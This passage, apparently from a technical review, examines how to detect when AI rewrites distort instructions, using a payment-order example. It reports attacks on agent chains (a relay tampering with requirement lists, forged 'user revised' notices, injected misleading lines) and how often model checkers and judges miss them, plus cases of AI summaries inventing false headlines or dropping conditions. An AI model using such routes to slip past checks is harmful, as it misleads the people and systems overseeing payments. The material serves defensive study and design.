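A judge needs a definition of what counts as a change. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave human validators a useful list for comparing sentences with their paraphrases. They had to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number or a name, altered the modality (such as "must" to "may"), reversed a comparison or swapped subject and object. They also had to reject any omission, weakening or addition that altered the claim.

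### What model judges miss

Model judges are much better at detecting wrong text than missing text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made 495 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 293 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it had an added or altered statement. Eight versions of a judge scored the notes against the transcript.

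When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges ranked the flawed note below the sound one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting each tie as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50. This is probably because an omission leaves no text for the judge to flag.

Telling the judge to look for omissions didn't solve the problem. With that instruction, judges that gave a yes-or-no answer flagged 40 to 42 percent of notes with a missing fact, but also 32 percent of the sound notes. Asking them eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly.

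The claim-by-claim method did help. In one version, a model listed the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and a separate call checked the note for each fact. This found 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of the sound ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure found 36.9 percent, with false alarms on 6.2 percent. The best of the original eight found 8.3 percent at a similar false alarm rate. Both new methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

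A three-line payment order should be much easier to check than a medical consultation. The eight judges also had to answer without reasoning first, whereas the single prompt allowed reasoning. Even so, the channel's owner should have the software list the manager's claims before it reads the rewrite, because nothing in "pay by Friday" would prompt a judge that starts there to check for Priya.

Automatic checks can also misread negation. "Don't pay until Priya confirms" and "Don't wait for Priya to confirm before you pay" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether a negation applied to a whole question, as intended, and agreed with human labels in 77 percent of cases.

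Model judges can also do worse as the writing improves. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two model judges with human annotators on texts generated from structured data, using 110 texts from an older model and 110 from a much stronger one. The annotators found 14 unfaithful texts from the older model, and each judge caught 11 of them. They found 9 from the stronger model, of which one judge caught one and the other caught none, and 7 of the judges' 8 flags on that model's texts were false. A judge that performs well on a weak summariser's output may therefore be of little use for checking a better summariser.

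An owner can test a judge before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with some edits that should change the judge's verdict and others that shouldn't. For the Delta message, the judge should flag a raised limit or the deletion of line 2, but not new line breaks or a faithful paraphrase.

### An experiment with signed requirement lists

Chen and colleagues compared code and a model as checkers in a chain of agents, which runs from an orchestrator through a relay and two workers to a final agent that makes the decision. They used 48 invented requests about IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Each request asks for the values of three settings and contains two mandatory requirements, along with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. In one request, a vendor must not have remote access if a security review is switched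 on, but the team would prefer the vendor to have it. An agent that loses the requirement will probably break it by following the preference.

The researchers tried six forms of handoff. In those with a requirement list, code checks the final decision against the list's predicates. If the code or the model checker flags a decision, the final agent gets one chance to repair it. After a second flag, the system abstains and carries out nothing.

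A run ends in an unsafe commit if the system carries out a decision that breaks at least one of the user's requirements, and in a conformant commit if the decision meets all of them. Reporting both matters because a system that always abstains would never make an unsafe commit.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, as percentages of runs. The last column covers runs in which the relay altered a requirement, and the others cover runs without an attack.

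| Handoff | Conformant | Unsafe | Abstained | Unsafe after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 91.7 |
| JSON | 43.8 | 56.2 | 0 | 91.7 |
| JSON with a model checker | 35.4 | 18.8 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 47.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 79.2 |
| Signed list, checked by code | 43.8 | 14.6 | 39.6 | 0 |
| Signed list without errors | 60.4 | 0 | 39.6 | 0 |

Putting the requirements into JSON helped little. Checking the decision in code helped a lot, even without an attacker. Signing made the difference when someone tampered with the list.

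Two other attacks did not alter the handoff. One sent a worker a false notice that the user had revised a requirement, and the other sent the final agent a notice that the requirement was only advisory. Across these two attacks and the tampering, the rate of unsafe commits was 69.4 percent with JSON, about 29 percent with JSON and a model checker, and 9.0 percent with the signed list.

The signed list reduced unsafe commits mainly by preventing decisions rather than improving them. With the list, 39.6 percent of runs without an attack and 97.9 percent of runs with tampering ended without a decision. In a payment channel, an attacker who can alter messages could no longer redirect the manager's money but could still block the payment to Delta.

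Even with an error-free list of requirements, which the researchers filled in themselves, the system abstained in 39.6 percent of ordinary runs. Better lists alone would therefore not solve the abstention problem. Qwen3-8B often failed to find a valid decision even after receiving feedback from the code on what was wrong.

With free text, a non-malicious relay that shortened the handoff to 120 words raised unsafe commits from 62.5 to 75.0 percent. With the signed list, the rate stayed at 14.6 percent. Rewriting a signed list breaks its signature, but the relay was instructed to keep the format, and the recipient rejected only 2.1 percent of the lists. A more aggressive summariser would probably cause more rejections.

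### Code against a model checker

Chen and colleagues also had a model checker examine the same decisions as the code, using the same signed lists. Its verdicts did not affect the outcome. In the runs with false notices, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code caught 48 of them (78.7 percent), and the model checker caught 36 (59.0 percent).

Code evaluates predicates exactly, so it could miss a violation only if the list misstated or omitted the requirement. The model checker could also make a mistake when the list was correct.

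With Qwen3-8B, the model checker's false alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's on 28 decisions that met every requirement. There was no such gap with the other two main models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, on 24 decisions each, so the high rate may be specific to Qwen3-8B. A stronger model or a better prompt might also catch more violations.

Checking with code also used fewer tokens than checking with a model. Averaged over all conditions, JSON with a model checker used 1.51 times as many tokens as plain JSON, and the signed list used 1.25 times as many. Some of the signed list's tokens went to the extra model checker, which a working system wouldn't need.

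### When the error comes before the signature

The study's central finding is that a signature protects a mistaken message from changes just as it protects a correct one, even when the change is a correction. If the manager's software signs a list that omits Priya's confirmation and an honest relay adds it, the signature no longer matches, and the recipient rejects the corrected list.

Such mistakes happened even without an attacker. Qwen3-8B's lists contained 85.1 percent of the true requirements, and only 70.4 percent of their items were correct. Most of the wrong items were preferences the model had listed as mandatory. These mainly cause unnecessary stops, whereas a missing requirement can let a bad decision through. Checking quotations did little to prevent either kind of error, because most of the faulty items quoted the request accurately.

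The researchers then added one misleading line to each request before the orchestrator read it. The quotation check does not protect against this, because the line is part of the text the orchestrator receives. The table gives the results for all three main models in percent of runs, except the last row, which is in percentage points.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with JSON, no attack | 56.2 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
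| Unsafe with signed list, no attack | 14.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| Unsafe with signed list, misleading line | 37.5 | 63.9 | 97.2 |
| The same, with checks before signing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary requests refused by those checks | 45.8 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Change in conformant commits on ordinary requests | −8.3 | −2.8 | 0 |

Every unsafe commit in the third row came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it.

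The first two rows also weaken the case for signed lists. Gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b seldom broke requirements with plain JSON, and without an attack they did slightly worse with signed lists because the code enforced errors in those lists. A test of GPT-5.6 Luna with only 12 requests gave similar results. With JSON, it made no unsafe commits when the handoff was intact, but it followed the forged requirement in 7 of 12 runs when someone tampered with the handoff. For models like these, signing is useful mainly as protection against tampering.

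### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues proposed eight rules for the step between reading a request and signing the list of items drawn from it, and tested six of them in code. The software must find a supporting quotation for every item and keep the user's own words separate from forwarded text. It may list an item as mandatory only if the quotation contains a word such as "must", "only" or "never". Every sentence with such a word must appear in the list, and exceptions must stay attached to the rules they modify. If any check fails, the software does not sign the list.

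These checks blocked all the unsafe commits that followed the misleading line. The completeness check contributed the most, finding in all 76 cases that the user's real requirement was no longer properly covered.

The refusal rates overstate the loss. Of the 22 ordinary requests refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have produced a correct decision. Another 7 would have led to unsafe commits, and 11 had ended without a decision anyway. Someone still has to deal with the refusals.

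The tested rules would do badly on the Delta message. Only line 2 contains one of the listed words, "only". A correct list would also mark the limit in line 1 and the Friday rule in line 3 as mandatory, so the software would not sign a correct list. If the list left out line 3, the completeness check wouldn't detect the omission. Managers' messages aren't worded like the requests in the experiment, so for payments the better safeguard is to have the sender confirm the list before the software signs it, which is one of the two rules that the researchers didn't test.

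The perfect blocking rate is also a best case. The attacks used three fixed templates, and the researchers took some of the words in their checks from those templates. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks. The requests were synthetic, with three settings and two requirements each. The three main models have between 8 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems of 2026. The study is good evidence that errors survive signing, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often they would occur or be blocked in a channel with a current model and real orders.

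### Comparing copies sent by several routes

*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) checks whole messages without interpreting them or managing keys. The sender's software sends each message over several routes, such as different message brokers, and the recipient accepts the version delivered by most routes.

With five routes, three carry the Delta message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. If two routes change the limit to 50,000 euros and recompute the hash, the other three still deliver the original hash, so the recipient accepts the manager's text. If three routes make the same change, the recipient accepts the 50,000-euro limit. If a route doesn't deliver a hash in time, the recipient still needs three matching hashes.

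The routes must be able to fail independently. Sending all five routes through one provider gives no protection against that provider, but splitting them two, two and one among three providers protects against any one of them. In the experiments, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes, and every attack succeeded when the attacker controlled more than half. As Lun and colleagues acknowledge, this result follows from the vote count. All their routes used the same underlying system, so they didn't test whether real providers are independent.

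They also tried a model judge. It stopped nearly all attacks in most tests, but it also blocked between 0 and 44.2 percent of legitimate outputs, depending on the task and the agent software. In one deployment it used 35 times as many tokens as running without a defence, while MIRROR increased network traffic but used no extra tokens.

MIRROR detects tampering between sender and recipient but not a bad rewrite. If an AI shortens the Delta message before sending it, all five routes deliver "by Friday", and the vote is unanimous. If a separate AI shortens it on each route, the wordings will probably differ, and the recipient will reject them all because none has a majority. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever the parties can manage keys, since a signature reveals tampering on a single route.

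### How many flags are real

If a channel carries 1,000 messages and 50 are distorted, code would catch about 39 of them and a model checker about 30, at the detection rates from Chen and colleagues' experiment. The usefulness of the flags depends just as much on how many of the 950 sound messages are wrongly flagged.

The researchers don't give the code's false alarm rate on its own, so the table uses an assumed 2 percent. For the model checker, the table shows both the minimum for Qwen3-8B and an assumed 2 percent. The last row uses the rates for Fox and colleagues' single prompt and is based on the assumption that all 50 distortions are omissions.

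| Check | Distorted messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 2% false alarms (assumed) | 39 | 19 | 67% |
| Model checker, 42.9% false alarms | 30 | 408 | 7% |
| Model checker, 2% false alarms (assumed) | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Single prompt for omissions, 6.2% false alarms | 18 | 59 | 24% |

In the second row, a person would have to read 438 messages to find 30 distorted ones. Reading all 1,000 would take little more than twice as long and could uncover the other 20. People who find that 14 of every 15 flags are false will probably stop reading carefully.

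As the AI that rewrites the messages improves, a smaller share of the flags will be correct, even if the checker stays the same. If 5 in 1,000 messages were distorted, the code in the first row would catch about 4 and raise about 20 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

These calculations use rates from artificial decisions and medical notes. The owner should replace them with rates measured on the channel's own messages. That sample should include many faithful rewrites, because they determine the false alarm rate.

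### What to do with a flag

Repair makes sense when the correct text is available. If a rewrite has dropped line 2, code can restore the manager's signed sentence. A second summary from the same AI could contain a new mistake, so it needs the same checks as the first.

An agent can also repair a decision, though with limited success. In the runs with unsigned lists and no attack, 31 of 48 first decisions by Qwen3-8B broke a requirement. After at most one repair, 23 runs ended in a conformant commit, 7 in an unsafe commit and 17 in a stop. The remaining run failed for other reasons. One attempt is a sensible limit, because an agent that can keep trying may eventually pass the check with a wrong answer.

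Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* that an attacker can use detailed error messages to learn what will pass, and can also flood the people who review flags. The agent should therefore receive only a brief reason, and the details should go to a protected log.

Zhu and Wang's own system denies an action that contradicts known facts, sends one with missing or uncertain evidence to a person for review, and allows the rest if the ordinary permission checks also pass. If checks disagree, the strictest outcome applies. The system may require a review when a model reports being unsure, but it doesn't relax any check when a model reports being sure.

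Ghosh similarly has the recipient's software class statements of fact as proven, unproven or failed. If an agent only says that Priya has confirmed delivery, the claim is unproven, and the software should ask Priya. If the agent supplies a record of a different delivery, the claim fails, and someone should find out why.

A question about what the order means should go to the manager. It should state the difference, for example, "The shortened order no longer requires Priya's confirmation. Should we still wait for it?" Showing both versions with the changes marked makes the question easier to answer.

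After the manager approves the payment, the software should load the current facts and run every check again before the payment goes out, as Zhu and Wang require. Otherwise, the payment would still go out if Priya withdrew the confirmation after the approval.

Some flags, such as an invalid signature or an unknown bank account, should stop the order immediately. They are also a reason to contact the manager by another route, because a reply to the suspicious message may go to the person who forged it.

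### The six distortions

In all three columns, the recipient has the signed original. Code checks the payment against a list the manager approved, and the two kinds of model compare the AI's text with the manager's sentences. The entries for entailment models are predictions based on how the method works.

| Distortion | Code with predicates | Entailment in both directions | Model judge, claim by claim |
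|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Holds the payment until Priya confirms. | The rewrite doesn't imply the original. | Can detect it if the judge lists the original's claims first, but may still miss it. |
| Changed value | Blocks a payment above 5,000 euros. | The rewrite doesn't imply the original, but the model may misjudge the numbers. | Usually detects it. |
| Changed force | Enforces the condition, however soft the wording. | The advice doesn't imply the order. | Can detect it if asked whether the recipient may pay straight away. |
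| Added instruction | Blocks the new bank account if a predicate covers accounts. | The original doesn't imply the rewrite. | Usually detects it. |
| False sender | Not detectable without checking the signature. | The same. | The same. |
| Wrong reading made before signing | Enforces the wrong reading if the manager overlooked it. | Detectable only against the sentences the manager approved. | The same, though the judge may repeat the misreading. |

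## Showing people what changed

When an automatic check flags a payment order, a person has to compare the AI's version with the manager's three lines. Software can help by marking the differences, usually with a text diff.

### How a text diff works

A diff program finds the longest sequence of words that both versions contain in the same order, allowing for gaps. It marks every other word in the old version as removed and every other word in the new one as added. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest shared sequence in the first i words of the old version and the first j words of the new one. With no words on either side, L is 0. The program then fills in a table with two rules:

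- If word i of the old version is the same as word j of the new one, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

Tracing back from the last cell of the table shows which words matched. The same method works on whole lines. If an AI deletes line 2 of the Delta message and leaves the rest alone, a line diff makes the loss plain:

```
  Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros.
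- Pay only after Priya confirms delivery.
  If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first.
```

Now suppose that the AI paraphrases the whole order as "Settle Delta's bill, maximum 5,000 euros. Priya is following the delivery. Any problems by Friday, check with me." In this word diff, square brackets mark removed words and braces mark added ones:

```
[-Please pay-] {+Settle+} Delta's [-invoice, up to-] {+bill, maximum+} 5,000 euros.
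[-Pay only after-] Priya [-confirms-] {+is following the+} delivery.
[-If she has not confirmed-] {+Any problems+} by Friday, [-ask-] {+check with+} me [-first-].
```

The program removed 16 of the manager's 24 words and added 10. In the new version, the recipient no longer has to wait for Priya, but the marks around "only after" look the same as those around "invoice", which the AI harmlessly changed to "bill".

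The number of marked words also doesn't show how dangerous a rewrite is. A diff marks 34 words in the faithful paraphrase from earlier ("Once Priya confirms delivery, settle Delta's bill (maximum 5,000 euros). No word from her by Friday? Check with me before you pay") and 26 in the harmful one. The faithful paraphrase moves Priya's condition to the front, and a diff can only show a move as a removal in one place and an addition in another.

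The words a diff leaves unmarked can also mislead. For the short version, "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday", a diff shows 14 removed words, including all of line 2. It shows "by Friday" as unchanged, even though Friday is now a payment deadline.

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes an alternative in which software pairs each sentence with its counterpart by meaning, then looks for changes within each pair. The recipient would see "Pay only after Priya confirms delivery" next to "Priya is following the delivery", which makes the change much easier to judge. Software can also sort edits by purpose, for example to hide spelling corrections. But "simplification" is a common category, and a model that put the loss of the payment condition there would make it sound harmless.

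### Seeing an edit and still accepting it

People often accept a wrong edit even when they can see exactly what it changes. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested this with InkSync, a text editor that displays each AI suggestion as a diff with buttons to accept or dismiss it. In one study, 35 people customised travel emails while GPT-4 alternated between normal and deliberately false suggestions.

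When participants saw only the diffs, they kept out 23.4 percent of the false edits. That rose to 43.5 percent when InkSync also warned them about edits that added new information and offered web searches for checking them. When a participant then spent up to five minutes auditing the finished email, the warnings and the audit together stopped or detected 73 percent. Each check took 44 seconds on average, so checking one doubtful edit in each of 100 payment orders would take about 73 minutes.

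InkSync's warning would be little help with a dropped condition. It appears when an edit adds information, and deleting line 2 adds none.

No published study seems to have measured how often people notice that an AI has dropped a condition from an instruction or turned an order into advice. The closest evidence is about false facts, translations and medical messages, so the rates for payment orders could be quite different.

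### Labels and Apple's notification summaries

A label such as "Summarised by AI" takes the least effort to read. The recipient then has to decide whether to look for the original, without any hint of what might be wrong with the summary.

Some people don't notice labels. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary, possibly in part because the label was in small type. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that people disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, but responded better to advice to check the results. Most already knew about the mistakes, since 70 percent said that generative AI makes them at least sometimes.

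Apple's notification summaries, which condense notifications on an iPhone's lock screen, show how little a label can do. In December 2024, the feature turned a BBC headline into the false statement that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the UnitedHealthcare chief executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared as a notification from the BBC, which complained to Apple. Willison (2024) mentions a second case, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested".

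Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, then called on Apple to drop the feature, according to Cult of Mac. In January 2025, Apple put summaries in italics, warned that they might contain errors and let users turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple also disabled them for news and entertainment apps.

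Only that last change would have stopped the false headlines. Italics mark accurate and false summaries alike, so "Netanyahu arrested" in italics looks no more doubtful than any other summary. Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26, but users had to opt in. The system has changed again since then, and *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) lists the latest additions. People who rely on news notifications can check the current settings on their phones.

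### One click to the original

A link to the signed original lets recipients find any distortion in the summary, but they have to open the original, read it and compare the two, and most people do no more than open it.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They didn't mention the references, to see whether the students would use them unprompted. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The sample was tiny and the students had nothing at stake, so an accounts clerk handling the company's money might be more careful. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as Kelley and colleagues',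 in which about 75 percent of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time.

An unopened link can even do harm. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which including sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources helped them judge when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on wrong answers. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow it, so a summary may also discourage this checking.

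For a message as short as the manager's, the best solution is to show the original without requiring a click. Its three lines contain 24 words, so the payment software can display them above the AI's version.

### Phrases linked to their sources

For a longer document, software can link each phrase of a summary to the passage it came from. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built a display that shows the summary beside its source. When the reader hovers over a phrase in the summary, the display highlights the matching passage.

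They tested it with 21 people, one of whom didn't finish, on summaries of medical notes. Some summaries contained errors that GPT-4 had actually made, and readers had to notice that the summary disagreed with the source to answer the questions about them correctly. Readers answered 70 percent of these questions correctly with links and 12.5 percent without, and the links cut their average time from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. On summaries without errors, the links saved about as much time, but the rise in correct answers from 75 to 90 percent was not statistically significant.

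These are the largest gains in any of the studies, but the questions readers were asked pointed to the errors, and a clerk reading a payment order has no such questions. Readers with links also reported about the same confidence as readers without them, so people who had missed an error gave little sign of doubting their answers.

The links can be wrong. Of 159 that experts checked, 129 were fully correct, 18 were slightly off in meaning and 12 were incorrect. A bad link can also look convincing. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that links cited by 14 models usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that the pages supported the claims less reliably. In the short Delta message, "by Friday" would link to the same words in line 3 and look well supported.

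A link to a single sentence can also leave out context. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared citations of different sizes and found that quality was a median of 40 percent higher at the best size than when models had to cite very short pieces of text, such as single sentences. In one example, the cited sentence couldn't support a correct answer because a different sentence named the person it was about. Longer passages keep that context but give the reader more to check.

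The main weakness is that when the summary drops a condition, it has no phrase that could link to it. Readers who check every link would never reach line 2. Kambhamettu and colleagues' display partly solves this, since holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers. For payment orders, the software should instead automatically highlight the source sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

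### A short list of changes

Software can list the conditions that the AI dropped, altered or added, so that the recipient doesn't have to search for them. The recipient reads a few lines and decides whether to hold the payment. The list comes from the claim-by-claim comparison that automatic checkers make, so it has the same gaps. If the checker misses Priya, the list is empty, and the recipient has less reason to read the original than they would without a list.

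*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes another way to find omissions. Software replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, then measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. Changing "Priya" to "Marco" in the manager's order should make a summary that names Priya much less likely but hardly affect one that leaves her out. Someone still has to decide which facts to test.

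The list should name each missing item. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, has a bar showing how many of the relevant source claims an AI answer covers. A similar bar could show a clerk that the summary covers three of four requirements, but the clerk would also need to know whether the fourth was Priya's confirmation or the word "please". *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) suggests a more useful layout that lists facts beside the summaries and cites the source for each.

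Showing people the evidence also seems better than giving them a verdict. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Ten of the 20 were not. Each person got one kind of help with the decision.

| Help | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
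|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| An AI's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| The translation turned back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions, with answers from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The highlights were at a disadvantage because participants couldn't read the marked words. The written assessment is more worrying because people rated it as helpful as the two methods below it in the table, although it more often led them to abandon a correct decision. In most groups, participants were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones.

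For the short Delta message, a display modelled on the question table would look like this:

| Question | Manager's order | AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen before payment? | Priya confirms delivery | Nothing |
| What happens on Friday? | Ask the manager if she hasn't confirmed | Payment is due |

People need to see the exact passages as well. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24 percent of annotators passed the attention checks when marking errors in summaries. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked errors and found that slightly over half were not errors. The researchers suspect that annotators marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in the source.

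### Reading the message back to the sender

In a read-back, the AI sends its version back to the manager for approval before anyone acts on it. The recipient waits while the manager checks the new version against what they meant, which nobody else can do as well.

People readily approve AI text, though. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about political questions. An AI wrote its own version of each, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

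Many of those paragraphs may have needed no correction. But separate readers, who didn't know which texts involved AI, rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale in the AI versions. Most writers had said they wouldn't want that. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warning them that AI tends to distort opinions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text.

Doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors did little better. Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained false statements or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. Three quarters considered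 the drafts safe.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a paper reviewing AI tools that turn medical consultations into notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Reviewers can see a misheard word on the page, but the paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because reviewers have to recognise what is absent. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

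If a manager carelessly approves a mistake, the software signs it, so the approval screen should show the manager's three lines, the AI's version and the list of changes together. A read-back delays the payment, and managers who approve twenty harmless rewordings a day will probably stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to ask for a read-back only when a limit, a condition, a payee or a deadline has changed.

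If the AI has translated the order, the manager may not be able to read the result. A back-translation can hide errors, so for a large payment it is safer to have a bilingual colleague check the translation.

### Who makes the comparison

InkSync has the model that proposes an edit label whether the edit adds new information. In a check of 200 edits, the model's labels matched the researchers' judgement 97.5 percent of the time. That is good enough for a writing assistant whose user can see every edit, but not for a payment channel, where the list of changes may be the only thing the recipient reads.

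An AI that has misread Friday as a payment deadline will probably report that it kept the deadline. An intermediary under an attacker's control can return an empty list of changes. The software that compares the original message with the rewritten one must therefore run outside the intermediary's control, preferably on the recipient's side.

The software also has to verify the manager's signature on the original before comparing the versions, and refuse to compare them if the signature fails. Otherwise a dishonest relay could delete line 2 and supply the remaining two lines as both "original" and "current version", and the diff would show no changes. It should take the AI's version from the screen or the agent's actual input, because a relay could submit a faithful version for comparison and deliver a different one.

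A second model can pair sentences or write the list of changes, as long as the recipient can also see the signed text. A plain diff is cluttered but useful as a backup because it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the order.

### The six distortions

The table assumes that independent software compares the AI's version with the signed original. Its entries are predictions based on how each display works. The table omits labels because a label looks the same whether or not the AI has distorted the message.

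| Distortion | Text diff | Linked phrases | List of changes | Read-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Plain if the other lines are unchanged, but easy to miss in a paraphrase. | Invisible, unless the software highlights source lines that the summary doesn't cover. | Clear, if the checker finds it. | The manager has to notice a missing sentence. |
| Changed value | Shows 5,000 as removed and 50,000 as added. | The link from 50,000 leads to 5,000. | Shows both amounts. | The manager can spot it by reading the amount. |
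| Changed force | Shows new wording, but not that an order became advice. | The reader has to compare the two sentences. | Clear, if the checker tests for it. | The manager may take the softer wording for politeness. |
| Added instruction | Shows the new bank account as added. | The new line has no link, or a wrong one. | Usually clear. | The manager sees an account they never mentioned. |
| False sender | No difference to show, so the signature check has to catch it. | The same. | The same. | The real manager can reject the order, if the request goes to a known address. |
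| Wrong reading made before signing | Visible only against the sentences the manager approved. | The same. | The same. | The manager can catch it, but approval makes it final. |
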